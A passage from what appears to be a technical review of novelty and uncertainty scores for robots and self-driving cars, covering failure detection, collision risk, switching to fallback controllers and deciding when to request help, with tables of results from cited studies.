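| Nearest-neighbour distance, features after the language model | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis distance, vision features | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
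| Learned density (variational autoencoder), vision features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Variation among 16 sampled actions | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The layer mattered more than the type of distance. Measuring the same nearest-neighbour distance after the language model instead of before it lowered the mean by 0.25, and on LIBERO it reversed the ranking, so successful attempts usually looked more unfamiliar than failures. Replacing the nearest-neighbour distance with the Mahalanobis distance lowered the mean by 0.11. The variation among sampled actions, which needs no reference data, was hardly better than chance on the real robot.

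Distance predicts failure here because the reference data come from the policy's training demonstrations, and many failures look different from those. The pen-lid task is an exception because the robot grasps the lid correctly before it slips, and the slip is hard to see in an image. No score exceeded 0.70 on whole attempts or 0.59 on single steps.

The figures for whole attempts are also weaker evidence of prediction than they seem, because they average in images taken after something has gone wrong, when a stop may come too late. O'Mahoney and Havoutis found that the gap between failures and successes widened as attempts went on, and that all the scores drifted towards greater unfamiliarity over time. If failed attempts last longer, this drift alone would raise their averages. The single-step figures avoid the averaging, but they are pessimistic because an early image from an attempt that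 later fails may look the same as one from an attempt that succeeds. Keller and colleagues, who scored only the starting situation, got AUROCs near chance within a task.

Single-model scores therefore have reasonable evidence for recognising visible failures during an attempt, and much weaker evidence for predicting them beforehand.

### Physical risk

In the obstacle course described above, Wang also tested whether model uncertainty can keep a robot from colliding. The arena measures 10 by 10 metres and contains eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones, which the robot senses only through 32 laser beams. At each step, a planner simulates 50 sequences of ten actions and chooses the one with the lowest value of

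distance to the goal + λ × risk term.

Wang tried four risk terms: the disagreement of a three-member ensemble of dynamics models, the shortest predicted laser distance to an obstacle, the predicted time until a close approach, and the output of a small network that had learned from recorded collisions. These are the collision rates over 200 episodes per setting:

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
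|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Time until close approach | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty apparently made the robot less safe. The rise from 26% to 34% is about 1.7 times its standard error, treating the two sets of episodes as independent. Wang used the same starting situations for every setting, which could make the comparison more precise, but reports a test only against the learned collision predictor. So the increase is uncertain, but the penalty clearly didn't produce the large reduction that the other terms did.

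The overall correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was weakly positive, at 0.108, although Wang calls uncertainty anti-correlated with safety. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, whose motion the models could predict once the robot had seen them. Disagreement was higher in open regions, so a planner that avoids disagreement may end up in narrow gaps between obstacles that it predicts very well.

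The result concerns the choice of target and isn't evidence against single-model scores. The score tested was an ensemble's disagreement, in one simulation where the robot couldn't observe everything, and Wang limits the claim to such settings. The planner's cost function also had no other term for obstacles, so the experiment shows that uncertainty can't replace a collision term, but not what happens when it is added to one. A distance-aware score could fail in the same way, because it would be low in narrow gaps if the training data included many of them.

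Whether novelty correlates with danger depends on how the logs were produced. Dangerous situations will tend to look unfamiliar if the logs come from a careful driver, since they contain few near misses, but a reckless driver's logs contain many, so the same situations would get low novelty scores. Wang suggests checking any proposed risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUROC is below 0.65. Model disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.60 for collisions, would have failed. The check is simple and sensible, but it requires recorded collisions, which designers of real robots try to prevent. There is almost no direct evidence on how well single-model novelty scores track physical risk.

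A designer who wants to measure risk could instead use *distributional reinforcement learning*, which learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. The spread of this distribution is meant to represent chance, not missing data. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked whether the learned spreads reflect real variation in returns in three small Atari-like games.

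The audit looks for trade-offs in risk between the two actions with the highest average return. There is a trade-off if, for example, one action always returns 5 and the other returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, since their averages are the same but their risks differ. There is none if one action always returns exactly 1 more than the other. Prasad measured the size of each trade-off as the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions minus the difference between their averages, which gives 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. To find the true size, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies of a state and played it 2,000 times with each action.

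The correlations between learned and true trade-offs, pooled over five agents per game, were 0.02, 0.05 and −0.03. In the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, 66% to 84% of the predictions were too large to be consistent with the true returns. The test confirmed no trade-offs in the 735 audited states after correcting for multiple comparisons. The agents' large predictions are more telling than the near-zero correlations, which are unsurprising when the true trade-offs are too small to detect. In a simple corridor with real gambles of known size, the correlation was 0.92 and the audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, so the method can detect risk where it exists.

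These results concern the learned spread of returns and don't show whether novelty scores work. But the same procedure could supply the missing test of value error, by restarting a simulator repeatedly from a state, averaging the returns, and checking whether the score is high where Q is far from that average. In one state that Prasad examined, the returns had a standard deviation of 2.3, so the average of 200 runs would have a standard error of 0.16, and 2,000 runs would reduce it to 0.05. Each copy of the simulator needs a fresh random seed. Prasad's first audit copied the random number generator along with the game, so every run had the same future and all the predicted risk looked false.

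## Can a novelty score tell a robot or a car when to switch to a fallback controller?

A gate on a moving robot repeats the same loop many times a second:

1. Compute a novelty score from the latest observation.
2. Compare the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, give control to the fallback controller.
4. If the fallback already has control, decide whether to give it back to the learned policy.

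The alarm in step 3 helps only if the fallback can still prevent harm when it takes over. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a tyre that its policy doesn't recognise, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the tyre comes into view at 60 m, the alarm must sound within the next 20 m, which the car covers in one second. If the alarm sounds when the tyre is 30 m away, the car hits the tyre at 10 m/s. A detector that recognises nine in ten tyres as unfamiliar at 50 m prevents more collisions than one that recognises all of them, but only at 30 m.

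Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also shortens the warning time. The number of pixels the tyre covers grows with the inverse square of its distance, and the Euclidean distance between images grows with the square root of that number. A pixel-based score that reaches 1 at 60 m therefore reaches 2 only at 30 m, so doubling the threshold halves the distance at which the alarm is triggered.

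A more forceful fallback can make up for a late alarm. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) describes a driving agent that gives way when every available action is too uncertain. It may then brake at up to 10 m/s², with no limit on how abruptly the braking starts. At that rate, the car in the example would stop in 20 m if the road were dry enough for the tyres to grip.

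### A fast navigator and a cautious one

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built an early version of this loop for a robot that navigates by camera. A neural network trained on images lets the robot drive faster than a conventional planner would. A separate autoencoder tends to reconstruct familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. When the reconstruction error marks an image as novel, the robot reverts to a safe prior behaviour. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than the safe baseline. If half of a route were familiar, the same speeds would save 17% of the travel time.

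The cautious mode also lets the robot collect data safely in new places. In *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter combines novelty detection with automatic labelling, so the robot can start with no training and gradually add to the environments it knows. Richter also reports collision-free driving at up to twice the speed of conventional planners, but that result came from an earlier collision model that did not use raw camera images.

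McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, tested a similar novelty rule on recordings from a small radio-controlled car. They trained the models in one building and tested them in another with different hallways, floors and walls. The rule called for a human whenever a variational autoencoder gave the image a low likelihood. They compared it with a network that predicts the time to a collision and calls for a human when this falls below two seconds, plus an adjustable margin. These are the percentages of crashes averted when the car drove itself for a given share of the time:

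| What triggers the call | 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image novelty | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Predicted collision | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Predicted collision and image novelty | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| Predicted collision, reconstructed images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble, reconstructed images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

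If humans took over at random half the time, they would avert roughly half the crashes, so image novelty seems to have done worse than chance. The comparison is approximate because one call affects several time steps. Image novelty may have done poorly because a plain wall often fills the picture just before a crash, and plain pictures are easy to model.

This is strong evidence against using image novelty as a collision alarm inside an unfamiliar building. It is weaker evidence against Richter and Roy's use of it, since their robot can drive cautiously throughout a new environment and doesn't have to identify the dangerous moments. But even recognising the new building would have been difficult here, because the likelihoods of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably.

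McAllister and colleagues propose the method with reconstructed images, which turns an unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking versions and makes a collision prediction from each. The predictions should agree if only the wall colour is new, but can disagree if there is a new obstacle. This improved the ensemble slightly when the car drove itself half the time, but not when it drove itself 90% of the time. Most of the advantage over the novelty rule came simply from predicting collisions. All these figures rest on the assumption that a human who takes over always prevents the crash, so they don't account for late alarms.

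*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) also tries to make novelty more relevant to the task. It uses the driving network to find the parts of the image that affect its output, then gives these to an autoencoder. It reports better results than earlier detectors. This method should help prevent false alarms about a new billboard but, like a learned task metric, it may also discard a tyre in the road.

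### Scores from the driving network itself

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, which computes a novelty score from an already trained network of any architecture. The score measures how much the prediction for a new input would change if the weights moved in directions that the training data hardly constrain. An autoencoder, by contrast, is an extra network that contains no information about the policy.

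For a network that predicts a single number with fixed noise of variance 1, let g be the gradient of the prediction with respect to all the weights. The score is

ε² ( ‖g‖² − Σ [ λⱼ/(λⱼ + 1/(2Mε²)) ] (vⱼᵀg)² ),

where M is the number of training examples and ε sets how far the weights could vary before any data. The vectors vⱼ are directions in the space of weights, and λⱼ is the strength with which the average training example constrains each of them. With ε = 1, a gradient of length 1 and plenty of data, the score is close to 0 if g lies along well-constrained directions, 0.5 if it is at 45 degrees to them, and 1 if it is perpendicular to them all.

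If SCOD used only the last layer's weights, g would be the feature vector and the score would be half the squared elliptical score. With all the layers, SCOD can flag a full mug that the elliptical score misses. The full mug may have the same last-layer features as an empty one, but its gradients in earlier layers can still differ, because they depend on what those layers computed.

A network with a million weights has a matrix of constraints with 10¹² entries. SCOD stores only the k strongest directions, estimated from a randomly compressed version of the matrix, which takes 10⁸ numbers when k = 100. Dropping the other directions can only raise the score, so the approximation leads to extra false alarms rather than missed alarms. At run time, SCOD needs a backward pass through the network for each output.

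With a classifier, the score also depends on how certain the prediction is. When the network gives one class a probability of almost 1, small changes to the weights hardly alter the prediction, so the score is close to 0. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers become this certain far from their training data, so SCOD can give unfamiliar inputs there a low score. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless found that SCOD detected unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than existing methods, with less computation, on tasks that included regression and classification.

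A car's planner also needs predictions of how other road users will move. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies SNGP to this problem on NuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. The average error of the most likely trajectory was 3.57 m for the ordinary network, 3.60 m for SNGP and 3.51 m for a version of SNGP that also uses prior knowledge. With half the training data, the errors were 3.93, 3.84 and 3.76 m. A distance-aware output layer therefore causes little or no loss of accuracy. But the comparison is open-loop, meaning no car brakes or hands over control when the variance is high, so it doesn't test whether the variance would trigger a switch at the right moment.

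### Keeping a way out

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, deal with late alarms by changing how the robot behaves before any alarm. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Their example is a delivery drone that estimates its position with a camera. If the camera system fails, the drone loses its position estimate but still has its orientation and velocity. Landing is a reasonable fallback over a field but not over a busy road.

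The controller therefore makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera's estimates. The fallback plan uses only the sensors that keep working. It must end in a *recovery set*, a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the drone safe indefinitely without the camera. Being on the ground in a field is one such state. The fallback plan has to allow for wind and for camera errors up to a chosen bound.

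Both plans must start with the same action, so if the alarm comes one step later, the drone has already taken the first step of a workable fallback plan and can carry out the rest. Sinha and colleagues prove that this keeps the drone within its safety limits as long as the alarm comes by the first step at which the camera error exceeds the bound.

In a simulated flight across a road, the drone slowed down and kept the option of landing on the near side until it found a plan for landing on the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback plan only after the camera failed, the drone crash-landed on the road. The alarm was always correct in these flights, so they test the planning and not the novelty score.

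Always keeping a safe fallback available slows normal operation. The car must never drive too fast to stop within the distance it knows to be clear. With 30 m clear and braking at 5 m/s², its limit is 17.3 m/s instead of 20 m/s, whether or not there is a tyre on the road.

Sinha and colleagues used a flight simulator to test a camera-guided aircraft taxiing down a runway, including the switch to a fallback controller. They trained the network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading on 40,000 camera images from clear mornings, then ran it in conditions that included rain and snow. The novelty score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They counted an estimate as faulty if it was wrong by more than 1.3 m in position or 7 degrees in heading.

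Sinha and colleagues set the threshold from 100 runs with known camera errors and tested it on 900 more. With the monitor set to miss at most 10% of faults, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. The other stops were unnecessary for safety, but false positives were still rare because they count a stop as a false positive only if no camera fault occurs, and some camera faults are harmless.

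This is good evidence that a simple novelty score can work in a closed loop when the fallback is well designed. But the test runs had the same mix of weather as the runs that set the threshold, and braking to a stop on a runway is an unusually easy fallback.

Some hazards can be detected without a novelty score. *SafetyNet* (2021) combines a learned driving planner with a fallback layer that steps in when the planned path would, for example, hit a bus, run a red light or cut off a car with right of way. In simulation, this layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, while passive driving rose by 29.5%. When a designer can state the hazard in advance, an explicit check is more direct than a novelty score. But it can't detect a tyre that the car's perception system has missed, and a novelty score could still help in that case.

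### Detecting a failed grasp

Stopping a robot arm is usually easy, but noticing early enough that an attempt is going wrong is difficult. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts because a set of recorded failures would be unlikely to cover every case. For example, when a single policy tried to put a square on a peg, it sometimes dropped the square early or late, sometimes left it tilted and sometimes never picked it up.

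They compared several scores, including random network distillation, and a new one called logpZO performed best overall. It uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful attempts into Gaussian noise through a continuous transformation. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector. If the vector has 100 dimensions, familiar observations score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 200 would clearly indicate novelty. However, training doesn't guarantee that every unfamiliar observation will score that high, because it uses only familiar ones.

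FAIL-Detect sets a separate threshold for each time step, based on the scores of successful runs at that step. This suits the upward drift in scores that O'Mahoney and Havoutis observed. If successful runs score about 1 at the start and 3 near the end, a score of 2 at the start would fall below a fixed threshold of 4, even though it is twice the normal value.

Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect detected failures more accurately and faster than the best earlier detectors, both in simulation and on real robots. It also takes less time to compute than STAC, an earlier method that samples many possible actions at each step. The hardware tests included a towel that a person pulled away during folding, a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a spill to be wiped up with a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones.

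The robot could still succeed in all of these situations. An alarm about the green towel would correctly signal novelty, but it would be a false alarm about failure if the robot went on to clean up the spill. If the score rises only after the fold has gone wrong, the robot can stop and call for help, but it can't save that attempt.

### Switching back

The aircraft in the simulator never returns to normal operation after an alarm. This prevents repeated switching, but it also means that any unnecessary stop ends the run. A robot that is meant to continue after an alarm needs a rule for when to leave the fallback controller. Switching back as soon as the novelty score falls below the threshold can fail, because the fallback controller's actions change the score.

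Suppose that on a certain street the novelty score is a tenth of the car's speed in m/s, perhaps because of motion blur. The learned policy drives at 12 m/s, the fallback drives at 8 m/s, and the fallback takes over when the score reaches 1, which happens at 10 m/s. The car then slows, the score drops below 1, and the learned policy takes over and speeds up again. The car keeps switching between the two controllers at around 10 m/s.

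The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting a lower threshold for switching back than for switching to the fallback. With a return threshold of 0.9, the car still alternates between controllers, but less often, as its speed varies between 9 and 10 m/s. With a return threshold of 0.7, it settles at 8 m/s, where the score is 0.8, and stays with the fallback until the street changes. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the amount by which the fallback lowers the score.

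Rapid switching can be dangerous even if both controllers are safe on their own. Let x be a car's error in position and y its error in heading. One controller changes (x, y) to (2y, 0) in each step, and the other changes it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. If they alternate, an initial error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and so on. In this example, keeping each controller in charge for at least two steps prevents the growth. Real systems also need a minimum time between switches, and the right length depends on their dynamics.

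The opposite problem is a robot that never switches back to the learned policy. If the fallback stops a car in the middle of a road, the car may be in a state that the policy's training data never contained. The novelty score then stays high even after the original hazard has gone. The fallback has to return the car to a familiar speed and position before the learned policy can take over.

### When a stuck robot looks familiar

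A low score can also mean that the robot is stuck in a bad situation that looks ordinary. Suppose the mug robot's gripper has jammed against the edge of the rack, close to where it often passes during successful attempts. The image looks familiar and no longer changes. The scores in FAIL-Detect use only the two latest observations, so they don't reflect that the gripper has been in the same place for a minute. If the limit rises over time, the jammed robot's score ends up even further below it.

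Scores that keep adapting during operation make this worse, because anything that lasts long enough becomes familiar. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) used random network distillation as a safety cost during training, computed from 44 numbers that describe the robot's own physical state. The predictor matched the random target almost immediately, and the cost became nearly constant and gave no useful information about safety. The cost also compared each error with a running average, so even a large error would count as normal if it stayed the same for long enough.

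A robot's recent movement is a much better guide to whether it is stuck than its policy's outputs are. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested collision warning signals on agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Signals from the policies' own outputs had AUROCs between 0.301 and 0.673, and for some agents the relationship was reversed. Movement history had AUROCs between 0.862 and 0.981, mainly because an agent that has just hit something often hits it again. Movement history can't predict the first contact. Predicting that required depth measurements, which had AUROCs between 0.759 and 0.832.

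A gate can use this by raising an alarm whenever the policy commands a movement but the robot doesn't move, regardless of the novelty score. The fallback then has to be a different controller rather than the policy's next-best action, because in the same tests only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a geometrically safe alternative that the policy rated almost as highly.

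## When does a novelty score lead to useful requests for help?

A fallback controller only has to keep the robot safe, but a helper has to do the task better than the robot would. Let p(s) be the return an agent can expect if it carries on alone from situation s, h(s) the return if it asks for help, and c the cost of asking, in the same units. Asking pays when

h(s) − p(s) > c.

The difference h − p is the *helper's advantage*. A novelty score is indirect evidence about p, because agents tend to do worse in unfamiliar situations, but it contains no information about h or c.

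Suppose the mug robot can call a remote operator, who steers the arm using the robot's camera. A mug in the rack is worth 1, and each call uses operator time worth 0.1.

| Situation | Novelty | Robot alone | Operator | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full mug | High | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| New patterned tablecloth | High | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Fogged camera lens | High | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
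| Narrow slot that the robot often misses | Low | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A gate based on novelty triggers three requests for help, only one of which is useful, and fails to trigger one for the narrow slot. A gate based on a perfect estimate of the robot's own chance of success would fix the errors for the tablecloth and the slot. It would still trigger a request when the lens is fogged, which wouldn't be useful because the operator can't see through the lens either.

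*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates novelty from competence for a robot policy that is still learning. It measures novelty with random network distillation on the policy's hidden features, and competence with the estimated return and the disagreement among five value estimates. The method uses these signals to control exploration noise rather than to ask for help, so it doesn't need to estimate a helper's ability.

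Whether asking for help works can depend entirely on the helper's ability. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, trained a policy to cross 8 × 8 grids of ice with holes in them, then moved it to 4 × 4 grids, where it never reached the goal on its own. Whenever the policy's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a language model chose the next move, using a prompt that described the nearby squares, the goal's position and the policy's suggested move. The agent reached the goal in 95% of episodes with a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, but never with one of 3 or 7 billion.

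The uncertainty estimate came from Monte Carlo dropout rather than a distance-aware score. On the small grids it exceeded the threshold at every step, so the agent always asked for help and the experiment compares only the helpers. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of policy and language model, but they tested the language models alone only on larger grids, so it is unclear whether the policy contributed anything.

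### The coin that moved

A harder problem is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent looks competent but pursues the wrong goal, having learned one that matched the intended goal only during training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall.

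The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent could ask the helper to choose its action. Trinh and colleagues set thresholds for asking from percentiles of each score during training and measured how often the agent got the coin at each frequency of asking. They did not assign a penalty to asking, so the experiment compares ways of choosing when to ask but doesn't show how often asking is worthwhile.

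They first tried five measures of uncertainty about the action, such as the entropy of the action probabilities. All five did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely at the coin itself. This makes sense if the policy has learned to run right. A coin in its path doesn't change what it does, so its uncertainty about the action can stay low until it reaches the wall.

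Requests at the wall come after the agent has passed the coin. If a level takes 100 steps and the agent passes the coin at step 40, ten requests at random times would include four before the coin on average, while ten requests at the wall would include none. Each request also gives the helper control for only one step, so the agent may run back to the wall as soon as the helper has moved it away.

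Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty score, Deep SVDD (support vector data description). It trains a network to map familiar observations close to a single point, and the score is an observation's distance from that point. The score did clearly better than action uncertainty when applied to the features in the agent's penultimate layer, but only slightly better when applied to raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

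Asking for help at random worked about as well as using Deep SVDD and significantly better than using action uncertainty. Beating an agent that gets no help shows that the helper is useful, but a score must also beat random requests at the same frequency to show that it chooses good moments to ask. Deep SVDD on the agent's features spread its requests throughout the level, much as random asking does, and the requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin.

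To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves, solely to decide who acts at each step. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the helper acting alone. The helper's advantage must therefore be negative in some situations, because otherwise the agent could not do better than handing over all control.

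The policy that received raw images asked for help in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never when no coin was in view. The policy that received only the agent's features asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. This is plausible because running right always earned the reward in training, so the agent didn't need to encode the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from those features would test this conclusion more directly, since a policy can ignore information in its input.

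If they are right, no novelty score on those features could detect the misplaced coin, however well it measured distance. The encoder that merges a tyre with a shadow on the road fails in the same way, except that here the lost detail is the goal.

### Nineteen environments and no consistent winner

CoinRun is a single game, chosen because agents misgeneralize in it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). It covers 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each one, the agent has learned an easier or more limited version of the task than the one it is tested on, while the expert is competent at the test version. The agent does not interact with the expert during training.

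For each step in which the expert acts, the benchmark subtracts a penalty of αR̄ from the reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1, and the agent earns 4 alone and 9 when the expert acts in 40 well-chosen steps. With α = 0.5, the penalty for those 40 steps is 2, which leaves 7, while handing over the whole episode leaves 5. With α = 1, the same 40 steps leave 5 and handing over the whole episode leaves 0. Each method's final result summarises its performance over several values of α.

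The designer has to choose the threshold for asking for help without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulate both, using a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent, the fully trained agent as the expert, and the original training tasks as the test. In most environments, replacing the simulation with the real test conditions hardly improved the choice of settings. But the method requires some knowledge of how badly the agent will do in the test, and Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not create a suitable undertrained copy.

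They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies for deciding whether the agent or the expert acts. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, was among the stronger methods. They also trained oracle policies directly on the test tasks with the real expert. Replacing the methods' own candidates with these policies substantially improved performance in ten environments. In the task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the worst oracle scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The gaps were larger in the other four robot-arm tasks.

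Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, did worse overall than simple confidence scores based on the agent's action outputs. Those scores significantly outperformed it in ten of the 19 environments, most clearly in the games and the arm tasks. Deep SVDD did well in a grid world with a gap in a strip of lava, where a version using the agent's hidden features and action probabilities came close to the oracle.

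This may not have been a fair test of feature-based novelty. Danesh and colleagues used the default settings of Deep SVDD without tuning. They also spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores, but used percentiles for the confidence methods. If nearly all familiar scores lie between 0 and 1 but one is 10, only two of eleven evenly spaced thresholds fall in the normal range. More seriously, the main text and the appendix describe opposite rules. According to the appendix, the expert takes over when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would call for help in the most familiar states. This may be a writing error, but if the code did the same, the results for Deep SVDD would mean little.

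The oracles provide better evidence about features. In 15 of the 19 environments, including the raw observation worked better than using the agent's features or action outputs alone. An agent trained only to act by itself apparently doesn't keep much of the information that would show when to ask for help, or doesn't keep it in a form that is easy to use.

### Referring cases to a stronger policy

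In the most detailed study of referral so far, Keller and colleagues tested a different distance score from Deep SVDD, Gaussian process variance. They computed it with their heads for SmolVLA. Each head stores the policy's feature vectors for the starting observations of the training demonstrations. The *backbone head* reads the features in which the policy combines its images, instruction and joint readings. The *decoder head* reads a layer close to the motion command.

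The helper was a stronger policy with the same architecture but more demonstrations. Both policies attempted each of 500 starting situations from ten simulated household tasks three times. The helper succeeded in about 80% of attempts. The original policy succeeded in 24% at first, when it had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks. After ten rounds of further training, it succeeded in about half.

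To evaluate a score, Keller and colleagues refer the most uncertain situations to the supervisor and calculate the combined success rate. If the policy succeeds in 50% of cases and the supervisor in 80%, referring a random half gives 65% on average. The referral measure averages over all possible fractions and is 0 for random referral and 1 for an ideal ranking by the supervisor's observed advantage. These are the results, where VFD (velocity-field disagreement) compares two separately trained policies:

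| How the ranking works | All tasks together | Within tasks | Within tasks, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone head | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Decoder head | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| VFD, two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 | – |
| Supervisor's advantage in an earlier attempt | – | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In the first column, the single-policy heads match the ensemble to within the margin of error. But counting each task's demonstrations does at least as well, as it did for ranking tasks by success. The heads mostly identify tasks on which the policy has had little training, which are also where a supervisor with more demonstrations has the largest advantage.

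A robot can't count demonstrations for a task that nobody has labelled, so a score that recovers the count from features is still useful. But the savings in supervision were modest. The original policy could handle 30% of the situations itself with the decoder head, and 21% with VFD, while the combined success rate stayed within two percentage points of the supervisor's.

In the second column, the same fraction of situations goes to the supervisor in every task, so this column is the relevant one once the robot has its task. The best result in it was 0.11 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.20). Even ranking situations by the supervisor's advantage in an earlier attempt at the same situation reached only 0.27, because outcomes vary so much between attempts. The standard starting situations within a task also differ little from one another. The heads were nearly useless for these situations, but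 they might not be for more varied ones.

### When the supervisor has seen the problem before

Keller and colleagues therefore created larger differences within each task by altering the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction. They trained new policies on demonstrations for all ten tasks. They trained the supervisor on the same demonstrations, but applied these kinds of alterations to half of its training samples.

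Referral worked much better in this test (last column). The decoder head scored 0.46 and VFD 0.40, and the confidence interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.10. This is the best evidence that a single-model score can choose useful moments to ask for help within a task, and can beat an ensemble at it.

The test was also designed to give the supervisor an advantage in situations that were new to the original policy, because the supervisor had practised those alterations. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the figures were 58% and 13%. Human helpers often have this kind of broader experience, but not always. Keller and colleagues didn't test problems that were new to both policies.

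Some alterations gave the supervisor no advantage. Moving the main camera hurt both policies about equally, although the decoder head detected the larger of two such shifts with an AUROC of 0.89. Partly hiding the target object made the supervisor 9 percentage points worse than the policy. In a related test, alterations that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 across all alterations. But some that the decoder head detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 points, while some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well reduced it by about 40.

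The heads can also miss a change completely. When the robot's reported gripper position was off by 3 cm, the backbone head's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The decoder head and VFD both reached 0.62, and a separate head that read only the robot's eight state values reached 1.00. The backbone head compresses 2,888 inputs, including those eight values, to 512 numbers, which probably explains why it missed the offset. For the mug robot, such an offset could make the gripper close beside the handle.

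A separate head for each input could also make requests more specific. If only the wrist-camera head gives a high score, the robot could ask someone to clean that lens instead of calling an operator to take over. But separate heads can't detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar inputs. Keller and colleagues gave the policy an instruction from another task that named objects not in the scene. Every head that read a single unmixed input stayed at 0.50, while the backbone head reached 0.93 and the decoder head 1.00. A robot would therefore need heads for single inputs and heads for combined inputs. Keller and colleagues haven't tested whether more specific requests lead to better help.

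The study tested this only in simulation, with one policy architecture and three training runs. It used the score to choose between policies before each attempt. The supervisor always started from the same position and never took over a half-finished grasp. No human gave help, and the measure did not penalise requests for it. The study also did not compare the Gaussian process with scores that need equally little computation, such as nearest-neighbour distance, so the good results may be due more to the choice of features than to the Gaussian process.

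### Asking for a demonstration

A robot can also ask for help in order to learn. The value of a request then includes the improvement in later attempts, so the condition for asking changes. In the earlier example, a call about the patterned tablecloth loses 0.05. If the operator's demonstration raises the robot's success on that cloth from 0.85 to 0.90 for the next hundred mugs, that improvement is worth 5. Novelty is a more natural criterion here than for rescuing a single attempt, because a demonstration usually helps most where the robot has little data.

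Keller and colleagues also gave the policy five demonstrations in each of 15 rounds, chosen mainly from tasks and starting situations with high uncertainty, and then trained it on them. The final success rate was 65.7% with the backbone head, 61.8% with the decoder head and 61.9% with VFD, compared with 54.7% for random requests. With three runs per method, the differences between the uncertainty scores are inconclusive, but all three led to higher final success than random requests.

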